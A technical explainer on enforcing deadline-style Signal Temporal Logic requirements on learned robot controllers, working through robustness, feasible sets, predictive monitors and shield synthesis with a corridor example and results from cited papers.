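# Enforcing time-bounded safety requirements on learned robot controllers

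## What is a time-bounded safety requirement, and what does it mean to enforce one?

A time-bounded safety requirement is a rule about what a robot does over a stated period, such as reaching a place before a deadline or keeping out of an area while a door there is closed. Before deep learning took over much of robotics, roboticists had formal methods for stating such rules and for building controllers that provably keep them. Those methods are harder to apply when the controller is a large neural network. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that such networks are hard to interpret and generalise poorly to situations unlike their training data. Enforcing a requirement at run time means checking or changing the network's actions while the robot moves, without altering the network itself.

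Suppose someone asks a household robot to find the TV remote. The robot's battery is running down, so it must also reach its charger within 60 time steps, whether or not it has found the remote. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, 2026) uses this example for robots that run on foundation models, which are large networks that turn sensor data and a written instruction directly into movements.

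The trained controller, or learned policy, outputs a probability for each action on a short fixed list, though some other policies output a whole trajectory at once. In Yüksel and Aksaray's simulations, the robot can move 0.2 metres forward or back, or turn on the spot by 30 or 6 degrees. The software draws one action at random using these probabilities, the robot carries it out, and the policy produces new probabilities from the new sensor readings. The instruction mentions the remote but not the charger, and the deadline is a separate condition that the policy never receives as input.

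### Why training does not settle it

One could train the policy to respect the deadline by penalising late arrivals, which may well make them rare. But Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) note in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that penalties during learning give no guarantee, even once the agent has stopped exploring and makes the best decisions it can.

One reason is that policies of this type usually turn internal scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every action a probability above zero. If a well-trained policy has a 0.1% chance at each step of turning into a forbidden room, it enters that room in about 6% of 60-step runs. *SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) cites this randomness and the cost of retraining a large model as obstacles to strict guarantees through training. It also notes that a policy trained with safety penalties cannot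 adapt to a new rule at test time, which matters if the forbidden room changes from one day to the next.

Rewards are also poorly suited to expressing deadlines. A reward for being at the charger is the same at step 60 as at step 61 unless its designer also includes time as an input. Manganaris and colleagues argue more generally that rewards and demonstrations cannot concisely define tasks that extend over time, and that policies can learn to collect reward in unintended ways.

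Run-time enforcement puts a separate component between the policy and the motors. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) wanted this component to interfere with a learning agent only when safety requires it. The guarantee then depends on the component and its assumptions, so it holds even if the policy is badly trained.

### A corridor with a deadline

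A much smaller problem has the same difficulty in it. A robot stands in a corridor of numbered cells, with the charger at cell 0 and the robot at cell 20. At each step it moves one cell towards the charger, moves one cell away, or waits. If x(t) is the robot's cell at step t, the motion is

x(t+1) = x(t) + a(t), where a(t) is −1, +1 or 0.

The robot must reach the charger within 60 steps. The direct route takes 20 steps, which leaves 40 to spare. Suppose the remote lies somewhere beyond cell 20, and the policy assigns a 70% probability to moving away from the charger, 20% to waiting and 10% to moving towards it. If those probabilities held at every step, the robot would on average be near cell 56 at the deadline.

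Other rules involve two more places in the corridor, a doorway area at cells 9 to 11 and the bedroom, which begins at cell 50.

### Writing the rule down

The requirement "reach the charger within 60 steps" leaves unclear whether arriving at step 60 counts and whether the robot may touch the charger and drive off. A program that enforces the requirement needs one fixed reading. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced Signal Temporal Logic (STL) for requirements on real-valued quantities that change over time. STL builds on linear temporal logic, which has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until" but no numbers for time. Expressing a deadline in linear temporal logic takes nested "next" operators. *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a response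 due within 2 to 3 steps. The charger requirement would need chains of up to 60 "next" operators. STL instead attaches a time window [a,b] to the operator.

The smallest STL formula is a predicate, which compares a function of the robot's state with a constant. For the corridor, let *charger* stand for x < 0.5, which is true only at cell 0. Larger formulas combine predicates as follows, where φ and ψ are any formulas.

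| Formula | True at step t when | Robustness at step t | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| g(x) < c | g(x(t)) is below c | c − g(x(t)) | 0 |
| not φ | φ is false at t | minus the robustness of φ | horizon of φ |
| φ and ψ | both are true at t | the smaller of the two | the larger of the two |
| φ or ψ | at least one is true at t | the larger of the two | the larger of the two |
| G[a,b] φ ("always") | φ is true at every step from t+a to t+b | minimum for φ over those steps | b + horizon of φ |
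| F[a,b] φ ("eventually") | φ is true at one or more steps from t+a to t+b | maximum for φ over those steps | b + horizon of φ |
| φ U[a,b] ψ ("until") | ψ is true at some step s from t+a to t+b, and φ at every step from t to s | maximum over s of the smaller of two numbers: ψ at s, and the minimum for φ from t to s | b + the larger of the two |

The charger rule is F[0,60] *charger*, evaluated at step 0. Arrival at step 60 counts, and so does a brief touch.

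A formula's time window starts at the step where the formula is evaluated. If the robot hasn't reached the charger after ten steps, the rule F[0,60] *charger* becomes F[0,50] *charger*. A program that evaluated F[0,60] *charger* afresh at every step would keep postponing the deadline. Requiring that the robot never go more than 60 steps without a visit takes a nested formula, such as G[0,600] F[0,60] *charger* for the first 600 steps.

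The window on "until" is easy to misread because it restricts only when ψ comes true, while φ has to hold from the present step onward. Yüksel and Aksaray use (not *charger*) U[0,150] *stove* to make a robot check the stove before it docks. Bartocci and colleagues mention that definitions differ on whether φ must still hold when ψ becomes true. The table follows Yüksel and Aksaray, who require that it does.

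### Robustness, by hand

The third column defines robustness, a number that measures how strongly a trajectory satisfies or violates a formula. In one example, a robot starts at cell 3, moves towards the charger, waits, and then moves towards it twice more.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell x | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness of *charger* (0.5 − x) | −2.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

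The value of F[0,4] *charger* is the maximum of the bottom row, 0.5, so the robot has met its deadline. If the deadline had been step 3, the maximum would cover only the first four entries and would be −0.5.

Suppose the robot must also stay at the charger for one further step: F[0,3] G[0,1] *charger*. The inner "always" takes the smaller value of each neighbouring pair, which gives −2.5, −1.5, −1.5 and −0.5. The outer "eventually" takes the largest of these, −0.5, so the trajectory violates the rule. It ends just as the robot arrives, leaving no further step for the robot to stay. Every STL formula is evaluated as nested minima and maxima in this way.

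Adding "never enter the bedroom" (x < 49.5 at every step) to the original deadline does not change the robustness. The bedroom requirement has robustness 46.5 and the deadline has 0.5, and the robustness of their conjunction is the smaller of the two.

Bartocci and colleagues give two properties that make the robustness value useful. If the value is not zero, its sign shows whether the trajectory satisfies the formula. Its size shows how much error the verdict can tolerate. With robustness 0.5, for example, the verdict stays the same if every position in the table is off by less than half a cell. When the value is exactly zero, the sign doesn't determine the verdict, so *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) uses the plain true-or-false definition. This case doesn't arise in the corridor because the threshold for *charger* is 0.5 and cells are whole-numbered.

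A high robustness score is poor evidence that a robot has time to spare before a deadline. A robot that reaches the charger at step 20 scores 0.5 on F[0,60] *charger*, and so does one that arrives at step 60, when one more step of delay would have broken the rule. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) describes this weakness and defines a second measure, time robustness, which is how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes. If the early robot stays on the charger, its arrival could be delayed by 40 steps without breaking the rule, while the late robot's could not be delayed at all.

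### How far ahead a formula reaches

The last column of the table gives the horizon, the number of future steps needed to determine whether the formula is true. *Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Constraints* (2017) defines it as the smallest n for which the states at steps 0 to n are always enough. *Distributed Sequential Receding Horizon Control of Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) computes it recursively, adding the upper bounds of nested time windows and taking the larger horizon when two formulas are joined by "and" or "or". For example, F[0,5] G[0,10] of a predicate has horizon 5 + 10 = 15 (*Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics*, 2019).

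Computing the horizon of one of Yüksel and Aksaray's test rules takes both operations. The robot must reach the charger within 150 steps, then stay there for 10, and keep out of the bedroom through step 160. The docking part has horizon 150 + 10 = 160 and the bedroom part has horizon 160, so the whole formula has horizon 160. The corridor rule has horizon 60.

### Three kinds of rule

Compare three requirements for the corridor robot:

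- Never enter the bedroom: G[0,60] not *bedroom*.
- Reach the charger in time: F[0,60] *charger*.
- Be outside the doorway area throughout steps 30 to 40: G[30,40] not *doorway*.

They differ in when a violation becomes visible. Bartocci and colleagues describe monitors that return true, false or unknown for an unfinished trajectory. For the bedroom rule the verdict turns false the moment the robot crosses into cell 50, and it can turn true only at the end of the window. In this corridor it is enough to predict the next cell and refuse a move that lands in the bedroom. (That depends on the robot being able to stop at once. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge.)

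The charger rule works the other way round. Its verdict becomes true when the robot reaches the charger, or false if the robot hasn't reached it by step 60. Until then, the verdict is unknown. No single move breaks the rule, because the robot can step away from the charger and still arrive on time if enough steps remain.

Under the doorway rule, the robot may stand in the doorway at any step up to 29. But if it is in the middle cell, cell 10, at step 29, all three of its actions leave it in cells 9 to 11 at step 30, so the violation is certain before the window opens.

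A deadline is a *safety* requirement in the technical sense, even though in everyday use safety means avoiding harm. Alshiekh and colleagues use the standard definition, in which a rule is a safety rule if every violation shows after finitely many steps and nothing later can repair it. The charger rule meets this definition because a robot that has not docked by step 60 has failed for good. "Reach the charger eventually" does not meet it, because with no time limit it is never too late to dock. Könighofer and colleagues include among their safety properties the requirement that a drone reach its target within 30 minutes. Yüksel and Aksaray use the word only for rules that must hold at every step, so a method said to enforce safety may not handle deadlines.

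### Shields and constrained decoding

A shield is a component that blocks or replaces a policy's actions at run time to enforce a formal requirement. It either gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces the policy's choice when it is unsafe. *Follow the STARs* (2025) adds the usual condition of minimal interference, which means that the shield treats the policy as a black box and intervenes only where a violation would otherwise follow.

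Constrained decoding comes from language models, where it can force the output to be valid JSON, for example, by setting the probability of every token that would break the format to zero before the model samples. SafeDec applies the idea to robots, where the tokens are actions and the constraints are STL rules. A softer variant lowers the probability of actions that would break a rule without ruling them out.

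The two overlap, since a shield that removes unsafe actions before sampling does much the same as a decoder that sets their probabilities to zero. One practical difference is that Kapoor and colleagues' method requires the policy's internal scores for each action, whereas a shield that overwrites choices requires only the chosen action.

Both need three things from outside the policy: an estimate of the robot's state, which in the corridor is its cell number; a formal statement of the rule, including the location of every region it mentions; and a model of how the robot moves. Yüksel and Aksaray assume a known floor plan to supply the locations. The motion model is needed because a grammar check looks only at a language model's output as text. To tell whether the token "move ahead" breaks a rule about bedrooms, we have to compute where the robot will end up. Könighofer and colleagues stress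 that a shield's guarantee holds only relative to its model, so the shield cannot protect against anything relevant to safety that the model omits.

For timed rules, the state must include the current step and whether the robot has already been to the charger, as well as its position. After a visit at step 25, for example, the rule no longer restricts anything. With this state and the motion model, the component can distinguish cases for which a monitor gives the same verdict. Suppose a robot is at cell 20 at step 50 and has not yet docked. The monitor still returns "unknown" because the deadline is ten steps away. But the charger is twenty moves away, so the robot has already left the feasible set, the situations from which some sequence of actions still satisfies the rule.

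## When is a deadline already lost?

When the robot is at cell 20 with ten steps left, the recording of its run contains no violation. The recording would even satisfy the rule if the next entry were "cell 0", but the robot cannot get there in one step. The formal theory of safety properties covers every continuation that could be written down, but enforcement depends on which of them the robot can carry out.

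### Safety, liveness and the clock

Safety properties contrast with *liveness* properties, which require that something good eventually happens. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat a property of either kind as the set of infinite sequences of states that meet the requirement. For a safety property, every infinite sequence outside the set has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to a sequence in the set. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, calls this beginning a bad prefix. For a liveness property, every finite sequence can be extended to one in the set.

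"Reach the charger eventually" is a liveness property, because any finite run can be extended with a visit to the charger. With the deadline, the 61 states from step 0 to step 60 form a bad prefix if none of them is at the charger. Any STL formula whose time windows all end is a safety property for the same reason, since the states up to the horizon determine whether it is true. This includes "until" with a deadline. Alpern and Schneider use "until" without a deadline as an example of a property that is neither safety nor liveness. In that form, "φ until ψ" combines a safety part (φ does not fail before ψ comes true) with a liveness part (ψ comes true eventually). A deadline for ψ makes the second part a safety property too.

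Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, attributed this shift to the passage of time. The requirement that a response come eventually is a classical liveness property, but the requirement that it come within a set time has "many characteristics of safety", because the clock keeps running. He therefore defined safety and liveness relative to a condition such as the progress of time. The condition matters in models where the clock and the states advance separately. If the clock could approach 60 forever without reaching it, no finite recording would prove that the robot had missed its deadline. In the corridor, every step advances the clock by one, so the clock always reaches 60.

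A bad prefix for the charger rule must include step 60. Suppose the robot has driven away from the charger since the start and is at cell 79 at step 59. Its trajectory is still not a bad prefix, because Alpern and Schneider allow any sequence of states as a continuation, including one that jumps to cell 0 at step 60.

### Slack in the corridor

Once we restrict the continuations to moves the robot can make, a single number is enough to tell whether it can still arrive in time. Until the robot docks, its slack at step t is

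slack = 60 − t − d,

where d is the number of moves from the robot to the charger. Moving towards the charger uses up one step and shortens the route by one move, so the slack stays the same. Waiting uses a step without shortening the route and costs 1. Moving away uses a step and lengthens the route, which costs 2. Since no action increases the slack, a robot with negative slack will miss the deadline whatever it does. With slack of zero or more it can still arrive by driving straight to the charger.

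The robot starts with a slack of 60 − 0 − 20 = 40. If it waits at cell 20, the slack runs out at step 40. If it keeps moving away from the charger, it reaches cell 40 at step 20, with 40 steps left and no slack. It can then meet the deadline only by moving towards the charger at every remaining step. One more move away puts it at cell 41 at step 21, with 39 steps left. This is the point of no return, the step at which the robot leaves the feasible set. The action at step 20 lost the deadline, but the violation doesn't appear in the trajectory until 40 steps later.

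A learned policy may not use its remaining slack well. If its probability of moving towards the charger stayed at 10%, the chance of 40 such moves in a row would be 1 in 10⁴⁰.

For a real robot, d is the smallest number of steps it needs, not the distance. Yüksel and Aksaray's simulated robot needs 23 steps to reach a charger 4 metres to its left: three to turn (30 degrees each) and 20 to drive (0.2 metres each). It needs more if there is a wall in between.

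### Computing the feasible set backwards

We can use slack in place of the feasible set because the corridor has one dimension and the rule has one deadline. For other robots and rules, we need the feasible set over robot state, progress on the requirement and time. *Model Predictive Monitoring of Dynamic Systems for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2022) computes this set for rules that join several timed requirements with "and", and records progress as a list of the requirements the robot has not yet completed.

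A check based only on the cell number would treat three robots at cell 30 the same way. The first is at step 20 with a slack of 10. The second is at step 50, has never docked, and is 20 steps short. The third is also at step 50, but it docked at step 20 and has nothing left to do.

The calculation starts at the deadline and works backwards. Let V(k) be the set of cells from which a robot that has not docked before step k can still meet the deadline. At step 60 the charger is the only such cell, so V(60) = {0}. At any earlier step, the robot can still succeed if it is at the charger now or if some action takes it into V(k+1):

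V(k) = {0} ∪ {x : x + a is in V(k+1) for some action a}.

This gives V(59) = {0, 1}, V(58) = {0, 1, 2} and, in general, V(k) = {0, …, 60 − k}, so V(k) contains exactly the cells where the slack is not negative. V(20) ends at cell 40 and V(21) at cell 39.

Yu and colleagues prove a general version for any motion model x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)), where u is the control input. In slightly simplified notation, the feasible states at step k with the list I still to complete are

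X(k, I) = the union, over all lists I′ that can follow I, of H(k, I, I′) ∩ Pre(X(k+1, I′)).

Pre(S) is the set of states from which some input leads into S in one step. H(k, I, I′) is the region where the robot must be at step k for the list to change from I to I′. In the corridor, the robot can cross the charger off its list only at cell 0. The union allows the robot to complete a requirement now or leave it for later.

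A list of unfinished requirements doesn't hold enough information for nested formulas. Under G[0,600] F[0,60] *charger*, the robot faces many overlapping deadlines, and one visit can meet up to 61 of them. In *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Nested Signal Temporal Logic*, Han, Li and Yin (2025) instead record whether each predicate was true, was false or is still open at every step where it matters. They prove that two histories with the same record satisfy the formula under exactly the same futures, so a program can discard the trajectory and keep only the record. However, each possible record needs its own feasible set, and the number of possible records can double with every step.

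### A window that opens later

Now suppose that a longer stretch of the corridor, cells 10 to 30, is off limits from step 30 to step 40. A robot at cell 20 needs 11 moves to reach cell 9 or cell 31, so it must start moving by step 19 to be out by step 30. If it is still at cell 20 at step 20, it has only ten moves left and can get no farther than cell 10 or cell 30 in time. The rule is therefore lost at step 20, ten steps before the robot breaks it.

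For an "always" rule, the backward calculation requires at each step inside the window that the robot is in the allowed region and that some action takes it to a state that is feasible at the next step. *Online Monitoring of Dynamic Systems for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) applies this operation once for every step of the window, here 11 times. The result is the same each time because a robot on open floor can wait. Before step 30 the robot may be anywhere, so only the condition about the next step remains, and the lost region is smaller at earlier steps.

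| Step | Cells from which the rule is already lost |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10 to 30 |
| 29 | 11 to 29 |
| 25 | 15 to 25 |
| 20 | 20 only |
| 19 | none |

Two rules can become impossible to satisfy together before either becomes impossible alone. Suppose the robot must reach the charger by step 60 and stay off cells 10 to 30 during steps 30 to 40. If it is at cell 40 at step 20, it can still satisfy either rule alone, since it has just enough time to reach the charger and is outside the restricted cells. But to meet the deadline it must be at cell 30 at step 30, which breaks the second rule. If it waits for the cells to reopen, it can enter cell 30 no earlier than step 41 and reach the charger no earlier than step 71.

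The robot therefore has to be past the closed stretch, at cell 9 or below, by step 30. This requires it to be at cell 39 − t or below at every earlier step t. A robot that moves toward higher-numbered cells from the first step breaks this condition at step 10, when it reaches cell 30, instead of at step 21. A program that checked each rule against its own feasible set would miss this earlier violation. The recursion of Yu and colleagues detects it because it computes one feasible set for all the rules together.

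### When the robot cannot stop at once

Once a robot has momentum, predicting its next cell is not enough to enforce the rule "never enter the bedroom". Suppose that at each step the robot can change its speed by at most one cell per step and then moves at the new speed. Braking from speed 4 takes 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cells. From cell 43, it can stop at cell 49, the last cell before the bedroom. From cell 44, even with maximum braking, it passes through cells 47 and 49 and enters the bedroom on the third step. Han and colleagues already count such a state as a violation, although the robot's current and next cells are both allowed.

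When the robot has momentum, the feasible set has to include speed, since a robot at cell 44 with speed 3 can still stop at cell 47. The violation then follows the point of no return by roughly the braking time, here three steps. With a deadline, the gap is about as long as the trip to the charger, so a lookahead of a few steps may be enough to avoid a collision but far too short to meet a deadline.

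### What a run-time monitor reports

Monitors that return true, false or unknown usually consider every conceivable continuation. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) describes this standard scheme, in which the verdict is true if all continuations satisfy the formula, false if none does, and unknown otherwise. Yu and colleagues cite *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (2011) by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart among the earlier work on monitors that return verdicts, and *On-Line Monitoring for Temporal Logic Robustness* (2014) by Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos among the work on monitors that return numbers.

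Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, compute an interval that contains every robustness value the finished trajectory could still have. The formula is certain to be true if the whole interval is above zero, and certain to be false if the whole interval is below zero. If the interval contains zero, the result is still undetermined.

For the charger rule, robustness is the largest value of 0.5 − x that occurs by step 60. If a robot starts at cell 20 and only moves away from the charger, its maximum so far stays at −19.5. Reaching the charger would raise it to 0.5. The interval of possible final values therefore runs from −19.5 to 0.5 at step 0, and is unchanged at step 59, when the robot is 79 cells from the charger. At step 60 it narrows to the single value −19.5.

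A monitor without a motion model has to stay undecided for that long, because its input doesn't rule out a jump to cell 0. However, Han and colleagues note that such a monitor can be attached to any system, even one whose workings are unknown.

Yu and colleagues' monitor uses the motion model to rule out continuations the robot cannot carry out. It reports "violated" if no sequence of inputs leads to a satisfying trajectory and "feasible" if at least one does. The monitor could search for such a sequence at every step, but Yu and colleagues expect this to be too slow for nonlinear systems and long horizons. They therefore compute the feasible sets in advance, and during the run the monitor only checks whether the current state is in the relevant set.

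The same method narrows the robustness interval. At step 21 the robot is at cell 41 and can get no closer than cell 2 by step 60, so the interval's upper end drops to −1.5. The table shows the interval with and without this narrowing for a robot that moves away at every step.

| Step | Cell | Slack | Without a motion model | With the motion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 | −19.5 to 0.5, unknown | −19.5 to 0.5, feasible |
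| 20 | 40 | 0 | −19.5 to 0.5, unknown | −19.5 to 0.5, feasible |
| 21 | 41 | −2 | −19.5 to 0.5, unknown | −19.5 to −1.5, violated |
| 59 | 79 | −78 | −19.5 to 0.5, unknown | −19.5, violated |
| 60 | 80 | −80 | −19.5, false | −19.5, violated |

### How much earlier the verdict comes

In one of Yu and colleagues' test cases, a heated room must reach 20 to 25 °C within 8 minutes and then be in that range from minute 10 to minute 15. With the outside temperature at 0 °C and the heater fully open, their model takes the room from x degrees to 0.86x + 4.4 degrees in one minute. To reach 20 °C at minute 8, the room must therefore be at least 18.1 °C at minute 7, 16.0 °C at minute 6, 13.5 °C at minute 5 and 10.5 °C at minute 4. A room colder than 10.5 °C at minute 4 can no longer meet the 8-minute deadline. In one simulated run, their monitor reported the violation at minute 4, when the result from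 a monitor without the model was still inconclusive.

In another case, a robot had to visit three regions, in any order, between seconds 5 and 20. In one run, the robot had reached a single region by second 6, and the monitor reported a violation at 13.5 seconds. In a second run, it had reached none, and the monitor reported a violation at 9.5 seconds, more than ten seconds before the deadline. Han and colleagues tested a nested rule under which a robot had to visit one region and stay in another for 2 seconds. In one of their two runs, the robot started too far away, and the monitor reported a violation at step 0.

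These are single simulated runs that the researchers picked as illustrations. None of them involves a learned policy, and we can't tell from them how much earlier the verdict comes on average.

Yu and colleagues also compute the states from which *every* sequence of inputs satisfies the rule. If the heated room has met all its requirements up to minute 14 and is then between 21.3 and 24.0 °C, it will be in range at minute 15 whatever the heater does. The charger rule has no such states until the robot docks, because the robot can always wait or drive away.

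The feasible set can be computed exactly for the corridor, but most robots are too complex for this. According to Yu and colleagues, the computation grows linearly with the horizon but may grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and even a single backward step is hard to compute exactly for nonlinear motion. Han and colleagues prove that their monitor raises no false alarms and misses no real ones, but the proof depends on exact sets. A set that is too large includes states that are already lost, so the monitor misses alarms, while a set that is too small causes false alarms. For safety-critical systems, Yu and colleagues prefer sets that are too small. If the corridor monitor required a slack of at least 5, for example, it would raise a false alarm for a robot with a slack of 3, which could still arrive on time.

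Even an exact monitor reports the loss at step 21, after the robot has made the move that caused it. To prevent the loss, a program has to test the possible next states before the robot acts. At step 20, the robot at cell 40 can go to cell 39, 40 or 41, and only cell 39 is in V(21). A shield can use the feasible set this way to rule out waiting and moving away while there is still time to reach the charger.

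## How does a shield enforce a deadline?

Before the robot starts, software can work out which actions a shield must block in every situation, so the shield only has to look up the answer during the run. *Shield Synthesis* (2015) proposed this for reactive systems, which are programs that respond to inputs step by step, and Alshiekh and colleagues adapted it to learning agents in 2017. Their method can enforce deadlines without modification, but it needs a model and its tables can become very large.

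### From a rule to a table of allowed actions

The method first translates the rule into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads one observation per step and stores only what the rule depends on. For F[0,60] *charger*, the automaton counts steps and moves to the state "done" if the robot docks by step 60, or to "failed" otherwise.

Another automaton models the robot's surroundings. It lists the observations that can follow each action, and it can omit anything irrelevant to the rule. Alshiekh and colleagues require the model to be conservative, meaning that it must include everything that can happen in reality. For the corridor, the equation x(t+1) = x(t) + a(t) is enough.

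Pairing every state of one automaton with every state of the other gives a product, on which the software solves a *safety game* between two players. The environment chooses any observation that the model allows, and the system responds with an action. The system wins if the play never reaches a failed state. To find out where it can win, the software starts with all states that have not failed. It deletes each state in which some observation leaves the system without an action into a remaining state, and repeats this until nothing changes. The states left over form the winning region W. In state g with observation l, the shield allows the actions

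{a : δ(g, l, a) is in W},

where δ gives the next state.

In the corridor the environment has no choices, so the winning region is the feasible set. The passes repeat the backward calculation of the sets V(k). The first pass deletes the lost states at step 59, and the 39th deletes cell 41 at step 21. The passes continue back to step 0, so nobody has to choose a lookahead length for the shield.

Alshiekh and colleagues apply a shield to a 100-litre water tank whose valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Up to 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open. The shield blocks any command to open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow could then fill the tank. They computed the shield from a game with 602 states in less than a second.

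They also tested a rule much like the charger deadline. In the video game *Seaquest*, a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield used the submarine's depth, its remaining oxygen and the number of divers it had picked up to determine when to force it to surface. The shielded agent never broke the rule and performed as well as the unshielded one. However, the shield read these quantities directly from the simulator, while the agent received only the screen image.

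The shield enforces the rule in any environment that fits the model. It also blocks only the actions it must. Alshiekh and colleagues show this by constructing, for every blocked action, an environment consistent with the model in which that action could lead to a violation. If the real environment does something the model rules out, the system wins the game by definition, and the guarantee no longer applies.

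### Before or after the policy chooses

Alshiekh and colleagues distinguish *preemptive* shields, which list the allowed actions, from *post-posed* shields, which correct the policy's choice. Both use the same winning region, but the same policy can behave differently under each.

Suppose the robot is at cell 39 at step 20, so its slack is 1. Moving away would reduce the slack by 2, so the shield must block it, but waiting is still safe. Without a shield, the policy would move away with probability 70%, wait with probability 20% and move towards the charger with probability 10%. With a preemptive shield, the policy samples from the two remaining actions in their original proportions, so the robot waits with probability 67% and moves towards the charger with probability 33%. A post-posed shield replaces unsafe choices with a fixed action. If that action is to move towards the charger, the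 robot does so with probability 80% and waits with probability 20%.

Alshiekh and colleagues also describe a post-posed shield that receives a ranking of actions and takes the highest-ranked safe one. If the policy ranks its actions by probability, the robot always waits here. One step later it has no slack left, and every version of the shield forces it towards the charger.

The post-posed shield has been judged the more practical choice for a policy that has finished training, because the policy needs no information about the shield.

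Both versions intervene late. The corridor policy loses an average of 1.6 steps of slack per step, so it uses up the initial 40 in about 25 steps. The shield then drives the robot straight back from near cell 35, and it docks at step 60 with no slack left. Minimal interference requires intervening this late, which works only if every move on the way back succeeds.

### What the clock costs

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) still describes the classical shield as the most permissive winning strategy of a safety game. If observations arrive without delay, the strategy depends on the current game state alone. For a deadline, this works only because the state includes the step count and a record of progress, and the number of combinations multiplies:

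| Robot and rule | Calculation | Product states |
|---|---|---|
| 100-cell corridor, one deadline at step 60 | 100 cells × 61 steps × 2 (docked or not) | 12,200 |
| 100-cell corridor, three regions in any order within 180 steps | 100 cells × 181 steps × 8 (which regions are done) | 144,800 |
| 10 by 10 metre floor, one deadline at step 60 | 2,500 squares × 60 headings × 61 steps × 2 | 18,300,000 |

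The last row divides the floor into 0.2-metre squares and uses headings 6 degrees apart, which matches the step sizes of Yüksel and Aksaray's household robot. Including speed, a moving door or a person in the room would multiply the number again each time.

Solving the game is much less demanding than storing it. *Shield Synthesis* gives the solving time as O(x + y), where x is the number of states and y the number of transitions between them. The one-deadline corridor has at most 36,600 transitions, three per state. The product grows linearly with the length of the deadline, but doubles with each additional region to visit.

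Building the model is the other difficulty. Alshiekh and colleagues call it the main downside of their approach, but consider it unavoidable if which actions are safe depends on the state of the environment.

### Clocks as inequalities

A shield can store ranges of clock values instead of listing every value. Bloem, Jensen and colleagues (2020), in *It's Time to Play Safe*, did this with timed automata, which have real-valued clocks that transitions can test and reset. The software represents sets of clock values as *zones*, which are combinations of inequalities. In the corridor, 1,891 combinations of cell and step are winning before the robot docks. Zones replace these entries with 61 inequalities, "clock ≤ 60 − n" for each cell n from 0 to 60. The shield still has to list every cell.

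A policy that controls a system in real time can also fail by doing nothing, which leaves a post-posed shield with no output to correct. Bloem and colleagues therefore identify the states in which any further delay would take the system out of the winning region. In these states, their post-posed shield may act without waiting for the policy. Their preemptive shield treats waiting as an action and removes it from the list of allowed actions, so the policy has to act immediately.

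Post-posed shields were tested on simulated platoons of 2 to 10 cars. A learned policy controlled the cars behind the leader and had to keep each gap at more than 5 metres and at most 200. With a shield, there were no crashes. Without one, 1,000 simulations per platoon size produced 703 crashes with 2 cars, 13 with 4, none with 6, 85 with 8 and 983 with 10. (One caption gives 10,000 simulations, but the reported average running times fit only 1,000.)

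The policies in this experiment earned more reward when the shield was added only after training than when it was also active during training, averaging 608 versus 342 with 10 cars. This is encouraging for shielding an existing policy, though Bloem and colleagues say the effect needs more experiments. The rule limited distance at every moment, so the experiment doesn't show how well timed shields handle a deadline 60 steps away.

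### When actions can fail

A safety game treats every possible outcome as if an opponent had chosen it. If the robot's wheels can slip at any step, the opponent can make them slip at every step, so no state is winning unless the robot has already docked. A shield for such a robot therefore has to work with probabilities.

In *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning*, Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya (2021) removed actions that could lower the probability of satisfying the rule below a required level. Their *time-product* decision process has one state for each combination of robot state, progress on the task and time. The method does not need exact transition probabilities, but it does require knowing which outcomes each action can have and which of them has a probability of at least 1 − ε.

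Let d be the number of successful moves that the robot still needs, and k the number of steps left. A slip uses one step and, by assumption, adds at most one move to the route. It therefore costs up to 2 units of slack, the same as moving away, and the robot can afford m = ⌊(k − d)/2⌋ slips, where the brackets mean rounding down. If it heads for the goal from now on, its probability of success is at least

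P(k, d) = Σ C(k, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to m,

which is the probability of at most m slips in k steps. C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the k steps are slips.

For each action, the method computes this bound for the worst state that could result, with one fewer step, and removes the action if the bound is too low. If no action remains, the robot follows a *go-to policy*, which always takes the shortest likely route to the goal.

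Suppose ε = 0.1 and the required probability is 0.9. The robot is at cell 5 with 11 steps left, and a slip can produce any of the three possible movements. Whatever it chooses, the worst outcome is cell 6 with 10 steps left. It can then afford two slips, and the bound is

0.9¹⁰ + 10 · 0.1 · 0.9⁹ + 45 · 0.1² · 0.9⁸ = 0.349 + 0.387 + 0.194 = 0.930.

All three actions remain available. If the robot ends up at cell 6, the next worst outcome is cell 7 with 9 steps left. From there it can slip only once and still meet the deadline, and the bound falls to 0.775. The method then removes every action, and the go-to policy takes over. In this example every action can have every outcome, so the method always keeps all three actions or none and acts as a switch between the two policies.

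The bound also shows how much slack to keep. With 35 steps left, a 90% guarantee requires room for six slips, so the robot may be at most 23 moves from the charger. A shield that assumed perfect motion would let the robot go 35 moves away. It would then have only a 2.5% chance of arriving on time, because every move would have to succeed.

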